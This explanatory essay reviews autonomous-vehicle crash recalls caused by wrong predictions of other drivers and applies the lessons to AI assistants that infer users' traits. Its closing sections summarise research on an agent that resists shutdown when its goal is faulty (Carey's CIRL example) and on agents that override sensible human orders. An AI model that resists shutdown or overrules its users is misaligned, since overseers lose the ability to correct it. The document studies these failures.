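On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, was about to turn right when it detected sandbags around a storm drain at the corner. The lane was wide enough for some cars to turn while others went straight past them. To get around the sandbags, the car had to move left within the lane, and a bus was coming up on that side. The software predicted that the bus would slow down, but it continued at 15 mph (24 km/h), and the car hit its side at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt (Pritchard, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*, 2016).

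The test driver also thought the bus would yield and so did not take over. Human supervisors offer little protection when they make the same wrong prediction as the car.

Google then changed the software to treat buses as less likely to yield than other vehicles. Of the fixes that companies have described after these crashes, this comes closest to adding a driver type, although the type is based on the vehicle rather than the person driving it.

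An invented example shows why such a distinction helps. Suppose that cars yield 95% of the time, buses yield 60% of the time, and one vehicle in ten is a bus. Software that ignores the difference assigns every vehicle a 91.5% chance of yielding. If a collision is ten times as bad as waiting, the automated car should go whenever that chance is above 90%, so it pulls out in front of every vehicle, including buses. With separate estimates, it pulls out in front of cars and waits for buses.

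On 23 March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives Cruise's explanation. The software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop ahead of the car. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car began braking too late. This error had little to do with the bus driver's willingness to yield.

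The two sections of an articulated bus are joined, so when the rear slows, the front must be slowing too. The software could detect the rear section, but it relied more on an outdated estimate of the front. Brown and colleagues describe a similar problem with running estimates, which can still reflect old evidence after a driver changes behaviour.

A following-distance rule such as RSS would have needed only the position and speed of the visible rear section. But the bus had just pulled into the car's lane, so the gap may already have been shorter than the rule requires. Cruise had introduced the faulty feature in January, and it updated all its cars two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 of them. The form does not mention injuries.

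On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight ahead in a central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo car was coming up from behind. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, and nobody was injured. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says its software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed in this way would move. Waymo does not specify where the software predicted the pickup would go. The software may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction its body or wheels were pointing, as vehicles normally do, and so leave the lane.

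The second collision shows one way fleets differ from human drivers. If two human drivers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of misjudging a badly towed pickup, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both misjudge it is one in a million. Two cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. Because the software is shared, one fix can also correct every car. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

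### When it expected another vehicle to get in the way

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco, without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this vehicle would turn right into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the car stopped partway through the turn. The other driver then left the right-turn lane, went straight and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car.

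According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the police found the other driver most at fault, citing that driver's speed and use of the right-turn lane. Cruise argues that a right turn was a reasonable prediction given the lane, and that braking carried the smallest risk of a serious collision until the other driver changed direction.

The vehicle's lane suggested a right turn, but its speed may have been evidence against one. To slow from 40 mph (about 18 m/s) to a cornering speed of, say, 5 m/s (18 km/h), the driver would have had to start braking about 49 metres before the corner if braking moderately (3 m/s²), or 25 metres before it if braking hard (6 m/s²). A vehicle still doing 40 mph 20 metres from the corner was almost certainly not going to turn. The form does not record how far away the vehicle was when the Cruise car braked, or whether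 it was slowing, so an outsider can't tell how much of this evidence the software had.

The car braked based on a single forecast, that the other driver would turn right. Braking would have helped if the driver had done so, but the driver went straight and the back of the car was in the way. The reflexive planner's override did not help because it relied on the same kind of forecast, an example of safety layers sharing the same errors.

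After the crash, Cruise stopped all such left turns and reduced the area where its cars drove. It released new software on 6 July, then gradually brought the turns back. The company concluded that the updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. The recall covered 80 cars, and the form does not mention injuries.

A wrong prediction also preceded Zoox's crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A passenger car was creeping out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi, and the robotaxi's software predicted that the car would pull out. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other driver stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi then braked hard but still hit the car. Nobody was injured.

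Zoox's software treated a yielding driver as about to cross the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi's evasive move to the right appears to have made a collision more likely. Steering right lets the robotaxi pass behind a car that crosses the lane, but takes it towards a car that stops at the edge of the road.

A contingency plan might have handled both possibilities. The robotaxi could have braked in its lane, which would have helped whether the driver pulled out or stopped, and waited to steer until the driver's choice was clear. It is not known whether the robotaxi had enough time.

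In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox describes the fault as "an inaccurately confident prediction" that arose only above 40 mph. The company does not explain why speed mattered. One likely reason is that a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 8 metres from 25 mph, so a slower car has more time to recover from a wrong prediction.

This is the clearest reference to confidence in the filings about these crashes, but a single crash can't show that software is overconfident. If the software predicts with 95% probability that creeping cars will pull out, and 95% of them do, it is well calibrated and still wrong one time in twenty. To show overconfidence, Zoox would have to publish how often cars pulled out when its software predicted this with similar confidence. Zoox may have checked this internally, since it confirmed the cause with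 simulation and analysis, but the filing includes neither the predicted probability nor the record of similar predictions.

Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, it resumed them in areas where its vehicles would not exceed 40 mph. It updated the software on 16 and 17 April, and the recall covered 270 vehicles. Limiting speed until the prediction was fixed is a simple safety measure because it doesn't require predicting the other driver more accurately.

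### Braking for a collision that was not coming

An automated car can also cause harm by braking too hard for a danger that isn't there. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within four days. Both vehicles were driving themselves with a safety driver on board.

Zoox describes the two crashes in a chronology it submitted to NHTSA. In Las Vegas on 24 April, a Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist alongside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco on 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

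The chronology does not specify which collision the software predicted in San Francisco. If it was one with the motorcycle, the prediction helped cause the crash. Braking may protect a car from a hazard ahead, but it increases the danger from a vehicle approaching behind. A planner that accounts for how its moves affect other people would have to include the rider's inability to stop in time.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox on 10 May 2024 and asked the company for records of hard braking. The agency's closing document, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), concludes that Zoox's vehicles contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist, motorcyclist or pedestrian, and three caused an injury. People usually blame the vehicle behind for a rear-end crash, so a count of crashes in which the automated car was legally at fault could easily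 have missed these.

Zoox released new software to its test vehicles in July 2024 and to its driverless robotaxis in November. It told NHTSA that neither problem had occurred again after 28 April, and that neither had occurred on the robotaxis. It also argued that neither was a defect or an unreasonable safety risk, because both were unlikely and of low severity. Zoox filed the recall in March 2025 in light of NHTSA's position.

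These injuries are a reason not to assume that caution is always safe. If a designer responds to the Google crash by lowering the software's estimate of how often people yield, the car could brake hard more often, and motorcyclists are among those most exposed to hard braking. But four collisions are too few to establish that braking too readily is more dangerous than braking too late, particularly since neither Cruise crash form records an injury.

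### Police officers directing traffic

The most recent cases involve people who direct traffic with movements and gestures. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software to improve how its cars respond to police and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view.

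*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo finished installing the update on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

An officer's signal to stop remains in force until the officer gives a different one, even if a truck passes between the officer and the car. If Waymo's car moved off because it no longer detected the signal, its software would have dropped an instruction that still applied. Cruise's software made the opposite mistake with the articulated bus by keeping an estimate that the visible part of the bus contradicted. Giving less weight to older evidence might have helped Cruise, but it would make Waymo's problem worse. The software needs to account for how long each kind of evidence remains valid.

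A crash in Austin in May 2026 shows how hard such events can be to interpret from outside. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the account Waymo submitted. At an intersection where police were directing traffic, a Waymo car stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and then drove in. A passenger car entered from the side at an officer's direction. The Waymo car slowed to yield, and the two collided. The Waymo car was moving at 8 mph (13 km/h). The report lists property damage and no injuries.

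This resembles the collision behind the recall, but neither account identifies them as the same event. The report doesn't describe what signal, if any, an officer had given the Waymo car, or whether the car could still see the officer, so an outsider can't tell whether the software misread a gesture, lost track of one, or proceeded because the road was empty.

In the other case, on 6 November 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes to keep other drivers back while a crew clears debris or a crash further on.

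*Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a video in which a Waymo heads past two patrol cars in the fast lane. When an officer swerves, the Waymo quickly tries to go around. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked the shoulder too. Nobody was hurt.

None of these accounts includes the software's predictions for the patrol cars. It may have treated them as ordinary slow drivers who kept changing lanes. Overtaking such a driver is reasonable, as is passing on the other side if the driver swerves again. If the software treated the patrol cars this way, Waymo's model was misspecified, because it had no driver type for someone deliberately holding everyone back.

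The software might instead have recognised the police but not understood that their zigzag meant to stay behind. Barmann wonders whether Waymo's cars recognise police only when the patrol car's lights are flashing. Hogan describes a normal traffic break as one in which the patrol car has its lights on. Finding the cause would require Waymo's internal records, because the car could have taken the same path on video whether it misread the patrol car or misunderstood the instruction.

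Hogan argues that a human driver who had never seen a traffic break would still hang back from a police car swerving across the road. That seems true of most drivers, and it suggests a useful default for software. When another vehicle's behavior fits none of the expected types, the automated car can keep its distance until it has a better explanation. Confidence-aware prediction works on this principle, but nobody has reported testing it on traffic breaks.

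California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways five days later, and Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other markets. The regulator mainly cited the cars' repeated entry into construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), so the ban is not an official finding that they misread the patrol cars. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the regulator wants evidence that the cars respond reliably to both emergency vehicles and construction zones before it lifts the restriction.

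### What recall filings can establish

The filings are good evidence that wrong predictions can contribute to crashes, because the companies had access to their cars' internal records and had little reason to admit a prediction error that did not happen. The filings are much weaker evidence about why the predictions were wrong.

The prediction errors in the filings about these crashes all concern motion or yielding, such as whether a driver will turn or how a towed pickup will move. None of the filings attributes a crash to a faulty estimate of someone's driving style. This does not show that style estimation is safe. The estimates may work well, but it is also possible that operators don't rely on them, that a jointly trained network uses them without storing them explicitly, or that the forms are too brief to mention them.

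The Part 573 form has a space for the cause of a defect. Cruise entered "NR" (not reported) there in both of its reports, as did Waymo in its towed-pickup report. Zoox filled it in for the driveway crash, but mostly repeated its description of the defect. Missing training examples, a poor sensor reading and a badly chosen penalty term could all lead to the same short description of a wrong prediction.

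Companies also write these reports about themselves, and their wording reflects this by presenting the events as rare. Cruise calls its left-turn crash a "singular, exceptional event". Waymo says the chance of meeting a pickup towed at such an angle is exceptionally low. Both may be right, but an outsider can't check without knowing how often the cars met similar situations.

Cruise is the only one of the three companies to give such a figure: one crash of this kind in over 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. With only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million (95% confidence interval). Most of those turns did not involve a driver speeding in a right-turn lane, so the figure does not measure how often the software fails when one is present. Cruise did not report how many such drivers its cars met, but if they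 met 100, for example, the software failed in 1% of those encounters.

Most near misses, such as when a car brakes just in time, do not appear in the public record. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report only certain crashes that involve automated driving, and one of the four collisions in the Zoox braking investigation was not reportable. NHTSA learned about the wider pattern of hard braking by requesting the data. Zoox's lane-crossing recall is an exception because it describes only incidents that did not end in a collision. The public learned of the Interstate 280 incident through a video.

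Needless waiting is even less likely to appear in a crash report or a recall, so these records undercount wrong predictions that make a car wait compared with those that make it go.

Cruise, Zoox and Waymo had all updated their cars before they filed the recalls for these prediction errors. Zoox made its first update for hard braking more than seven months before it filed that recall. A recall announcement therefore doesn't reliably show whether the cars on the road that day still have the fault.

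It is also hard to judge how well the fixes work. Cruise determined that its new software would have avoided the left-turn crash. That check is useful, but avoiding a recorded crash is much easier than avoiding a new one, because the developers already know what the other driver will do. NHTSA had better evidence in the Zoox braking case, where the company supplied data from after the update.

### Fleet crash rates

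A few crashes can't show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers overall. According to Potter, Waymo claims that its cars, when driving without a human at the wheel, have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers.

Small differences in method can't easily explain reductions this large. The reductions cover crashes of every type, including those unrelated to the faults that led to recalls. But they don't measure how well the software predicts other drivers.

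Waymo's cars could have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still be worse at predicting what other people will do, because an automated car never drives drunk or looks at a phone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18. If misjudging whether someone would yield caused 4 of the human drivers' crashes and 6 of Waymo's, the software would be 50% worse at that task and still have 82% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's software may instead be better than people at predicting drivers, and the overall crash rate can't show which is true.

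Waymo compares its cars with what it calls statistically comparable human benchmarks. Because Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, analysts deciding which human driving is comparable have to allow for differences in roads, weather and traffic. A human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating that average improves public safety, but it is a lower standard than matching a careful, attentive driver.

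The figures are especially weak evidence about highway merges, because Waymo began expanding onto freeways only in 2025 and, before the suspension, offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas. Its cars could have an excellent record on city streets and still judge other drivers poorly at highway speed.

A fleet's crash rate also averages over many versions of the software. An update that makes the cars more assertive could raise the risk for several weeks without noticeably changing a rate calculated over years. Cars in a fleet can also make the same mistake, as the two collisions with one pickup showed, so a statistical test that treats every crash as independent will overstate the certainty of its result.

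A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate and still be recalled for a wrong prediction. To directly compare how well the software and human drivers predict, a researcher would need to know how often each faced similar uncertain encounters and how those encounters ended, including near misses and unnecessary waits. Neither the recall filings nor the two headline percentages include those counts.

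### The cases compared

| Case | What the software expected | What the car did | What the other person did | Harm | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and the bus, 2016 | The bus would slow down | Moved left around sandbags | Kept going straight | Vehicle damage, no injuries | Software expects buses to yield less readily |
| Cruise's left turn, 2022 | An oncoming driver would turn right | Braked partway through the turn | Left the right-turn lane at speed and went straight | Collision; form does not mention injuries | Pause on such turns, then better prediction |
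| Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023 | The hidden front section was still moving forward | Braked too late | Slowed the bus | Rear-end collision; form does not mention injuries | Software update within two days |
| Waymo and the towed pickup, 2023 | Wrong path for the pickup; details not given | Two cars hit it, minutes apart | Towed it backwards at an angle | Two low-speed collisions, no injuries | Software update for all affected cars |
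| Zoox's hard braking, 2024 | In one crash, a collision that was not coming; in another, it overreacted to a bicyclist | Braked unnecessarily hard | Motorcyclists came up from behind | NHTSA linked four collisions to hard braking, three with an injury | Software updates in July and November 2024 |
| Zoox and the creeping car, 2025 | The car would pull out | Slowed and steered right, then braked hard | Stopped to yield | Collision, no injuries | Temporary limits on where the vehicles drove, then a software update |
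| Waymo and police hand signals, recalled 2026 | Not disclosed | Failed to stay stopped | The officer was temporarily out of view | At least one collision | Software update finished on 6 November |
| Waymo and the traffic break, 2026 | Not disclosed | Tried to pass the patrol cars | Swerved to hold it back | No injuries | Freeway service suspended; no specific fix announced |

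## What the driving evidence implies for other AI agents that model people

AI assistants also act on guesses about people. An assistant may infer from a few messages that a user is a beginner, a parent or short of money, and adjust its advice. The driving evidence suggests four rules: keep several possibilities open until a high-stakes step, count each piece of evidence once, leave room for people who fit none of the assumed types, and keep some limits that do not depend on the guess. A rule that helps in traffic may not help in conversation, so each needs support from outside driving.

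The biggest difference is in how much feedback the agents get on their mistakes. A car that misjudges a driver in a merge usually detects the error within seconds, because the gap closes. If an assistant suggests too low a salary to a job applicant, neither may ever discover the mistake. Cars also make one common mistake that goes unnoticed, waiting for a driver who would have yielded, but most of an assistant's mistakes may go unnoticed.

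Physics and traffic rules also narrow down what a driver might do next, while hardly anything limits what a user might want. On the other hand, a car has to edge over to find out what another driver intends, while an assistant can usually just ask the user, and waiting for the reply rarely endangers anyone.

### Language models that infer users' traits

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) added a question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. Two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, still responded differently to different groups. In some subject areas, more than half of the questions produced a statistically significant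 difference between Black and White users, or between women and men.

That figure counts differences without measuring their size. For yes/no questions, the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can shift without changing the answer. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence has the most effect.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, ran a similar test on three other open models and recorded the actual answers. The largest significant salary difference between groups was about $570, and in the other areas at most 2.5 answers in 50 changed. Individual conversations mattered far more, as the recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000 depending on which one came before the question.

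The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven traits of each user. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as job hunting or travel, was the best predictor of the advice. Similarly, an encoder meant to capture a driver's style can pick up the road instead. An audit that compares only group averages would miss most of the variation in the advice.

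Stereotypes have a stronger effect when the cues are concentrated. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 scripted conversations to test three small open models. In some, the user stated a gender and then asked six questions about interests stereotypically linked to another gender. Llama 3.1 8B represented the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time, as measured by a simple classifier that read the model's internal values. The effect on answers was smaller. Only Gemma 2 9B consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, in an extra 8% to 26% of answers.

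When users directly asked the models about a trait they had not stated, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, even when their internal values indicated that group. Users therefore can't reliably discover an assistant's assumptions by asking about them.

Models also invent personal details. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models on the benchmark MirageBench. Each model received three facts about each of 150 fictional people and did tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged 143,616 claims in the responses. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims lacked adequate support in the three facts. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 95% of a sample of 400.

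Nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without guessing, and the rate of unsupported claims was 59% for that task, compared with 27% for the gift task. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these percentages measure how freely models guess when a task invites it and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary answer is wrong.

There is much less evidence about how such guesses affect people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, told its models not to speculate about participants and lists the effects of inferred traits as an important gap.

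### Keeping several possibilities open

An assistant can commit to a guess too early, much like a planner that prepares only for the most likely type of driver. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on tasks with complete instructions and on the same kind of task with the instructions spread over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out. The models often filled in missing details early, attempted a final answer and then relied on it too heavily.

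*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that an early, tentative answer is not necessarily a mistake, because a real user can correct it. The benchmark's simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, just as replayed cars do not react to the software's mistakes. The 39% may therefore overstate the problem for users who correct wrong assumptions, but it may be about right for users who don't notice them.

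The case for keeping options open should be stronger for assistants than for cars, since asking a question is usually less risky than edging into a lane. The harder part is recognising which steps could do harm. Deleting files is an obvious example, but a sentence giving a salary figure looks like any other, even though the user may rely on it in a negotiation the next day.

### Counting shared evidence

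Language models can treat repeated text as independent confirmation, just as driving software can count ten video frames of one slowdown as ten observations. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave language models copies of a single news report. Llama 3.2 accepted the claim 6% of the time after one report and 71% after three copies from different outlets, even though the prompt listed the same original source for all three. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate changed much less, but when a note pointed out the single source, it rejected every claim, including true ones.

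Counting each source only once can also be wrong. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight to give several reports from one source when each report is right 65% of the time. The table applies those weights to three agreeing reports on a yes/no question, starting from a 50% probability. Correlation here means how closely the reports' errors go together.

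| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Software that counts every report would always estimate 86%, and software that counts each source once would always estimate 65%. At a correlation of 0.3, the first estimate is about ten percentage points too high and the second is about ten points too low.

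Shao and colleagues then gave such problems to four commercial models and told them how strongly the reports were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without help. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three exact copies almost as if they were three independent reports. Telling the models to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent.

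The strongest models can therefore do this calculation when they know the correlation, but an assistant seldom knows it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions, but it warns that three agents built on the same model or document collection may provide much less independent information than their three messages appear to contain.

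An assistant can also mistake its own earlier guesses for new evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models with chains of reports that only quoted the model's previous estimate. After eight reports, estimates had moved by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 73% or 27%. Extra training reduced this drift by about 90% while leaving the models responsive to new evidence. However, the prompts identified which reports repeated the model's own estimates, and an assistant's memory may not include that information.

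The memory test in Sun and colleagues' MirageBench suggests how such a loop could start. Over eight rounds of conversation, nine of the 12 models added guesses about the user at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest later removed only 0.4% to 5% of them. The test used two invented users, and its prompt included an instruction to preserve earlier entries, so it is weak evidence about commercial products.

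Repetition is also harder to interpret in conversation than in video of driving, from which researchers can measure how long a driver's behaviour stays correlated. A user who mentions an allergy three times has supplied one fact, but has probably also shown that it matters.

### Partners who do not behave as expected

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested how software trained with copies of itself performs when it plays with people. The experiments used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and earn a joint score by cooking and serving onion soup. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Others learned by playing with a program that imitated recorded human players.

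The first group of agents did very well when paired with similar agents and much worse with a simulated human built from separate recordings. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human imitation outscored the alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two.

The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained with agents like themselves usually acted as if everyone would move around the ring in the same direction, and they kept colliding with the human player until that person gave way. A good joint score can therefore hide how much of the adapting the person did. The same could be true of an assistant whose users have learned which phrasings work.

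A rough model of people did not always help. A planning program did well with an exact model of its simulated partner but got stuck in loops when its model came from different recordings.

Training with more varied partners helps only if some of them behave like the people the agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient choice, so every training partner that plays for points makes it. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. Training with thousands more partners who make onion soup would not prevent this.

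Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent across many kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied kitchens, and reports better coordination than earlier methods. In its human test, 73 participants played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens.

Unlike an agent that has never met a person, language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing. Their problem is more likely to be people who differ from the usual pattern. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models had to infer users' preferences from hints in past conversations. They were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a stereotype and 33.0% when it went against one. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from another person's. For example, when a user asks for help choosing a gift for a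 friend, a model can easily mistake the friend's tastes for the user's.

### How much a small error matters

No model of human behaviour is exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can lead to either a small or a very large error in the inferred preferences.

In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, the proof shows that inferred preferences can be badly wrong for some possible person, however closely the assumed model matches that person. It constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data and almost nothing else. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in such a targeted way.

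The good result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. When the condition holds,

expected squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the model of behaviour

where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the behaviour model then halves the limit on the preference error.

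Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of short-sighted or misinformed people. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, and the inferred goal became more accurate as the assumed model moved closer to the human data. They pooled all ten players into one average player, so the test doesn't show how accurate the inference would be for someone unlike the rest.

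The formula guarantees little about such people. It measures model error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if a person does something to which the model assigns zero probability. The limit on the preference error is then infinite too. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough data would identify a single set of preferences, but a few seconds of driving or three facts about a user are not enough. Even a small error in the preferences can change a decision, as in a merge when the probability of yielding is close to the threshold.

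### Assistance games

One proposal builds uncertainty about the person into the agent's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formulates an assistance game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with probabilities over the human's possible preferences and updates them as the human acts. This has the same mathematical form as planning with a hidden driver type, except that two drivers usually have separate goals.

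An invented example shows why such an agent would ask questions. An assistant has drafted an email and estimates a 90% chance that the user wants it sent now. Sending it has a value of 1 if the user does and −20 if not, so the expected value of sending is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Doing nothing has a value of 0. If asking a question lowers the value by 0.1 and the user answers correctly, the expected value of asking is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the assistant asks.

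Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the method to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

Considering many possibilities does not help an agent if the right one is missing. If the email assistant's model leaves out users who want to wait, the assistant values sending at 1 and asking at 0.9, so it sends the email without asking. An agent can also misread the evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the agent's update depends on an assumption about how the human would act under each possible goal. If that assumption is wrong, more observations can make the agent more certain of the wrong goal.

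*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when an agent that infers what a person wants should follow that person's orders. If its model of the person is correct, the agent does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives poor orders. If the model is incomplete, the agent may reject a sensible order. Suppose a heating assistant's model includes only people who want as much heat as possible and people who want as little as possible. Neither group would choose the middle setting, so the assistant has no reason to follow a request for it.

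In their simulations, agents whose models lacked something people cared about obeyed too little. Agents whose models included irrelevant considerations leaned towards obedience and still did better than agents that always obeyed. This fits Sunberg and Kochenderfer's advice to err towards too wide a range of driver settings.

Some critics doubt that a wider range would be enough. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assume that some utility function can represent that person's values.

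### Limits that do not depend on the guess

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which uncertainty about preferences does not make an agent accept a shutdown order. The agent has a 10% chance of a programming error that makes it count a harm as a benefit. In half of those cases, the human loses 50 units because of the agent's mistake, an average loss of 2.5 units across all cases. The human can gain at most 2 units. A shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty agent is sure that it should continue.

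If the programmers instead make the agent obey shutdown orders regardless of what it believes, the human can gain 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the agent can avoid the situation where the order works. Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so the example shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

A model's ratings of its own guesses are a poor substitute for a limit set from outside the model. In Sun and colleagues' MirageBench, Qwen3-8B rated 13% of its claims about users as unsupported, while a separate judge rated 49% as unsupported. Across the 12 models, those that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to have the most, although with so few models this pattern could be due to chance. The same problem can occur in a car, as Zoox's recall for "an inaccurately confident prediction" shows.

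Outside limits are harder to define for an assistant than for a car. A minimum following distance depends only on speeds, positions and assumptions about braking, but harm in a conversation often depends on who the user is. For questions that should have the same answer for everyone, a developer could compare the assistant's answers with and without the earlier conversation. The developer would then see the $20,000 salary swings without estimating the user's traits.

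The same check would be wrong for medical questions, because a child and an adult may need different doses. The assistant could instead adjust its answer only to facts the user has stated, and ask for any important fact that is missing. Developers would still have to test whether the model keeps to the stated facts, since in Neplenbroek and colleagues' scripted conversations, models sometimes relied on stereotyped interests instead of the gender the user had given at the start.
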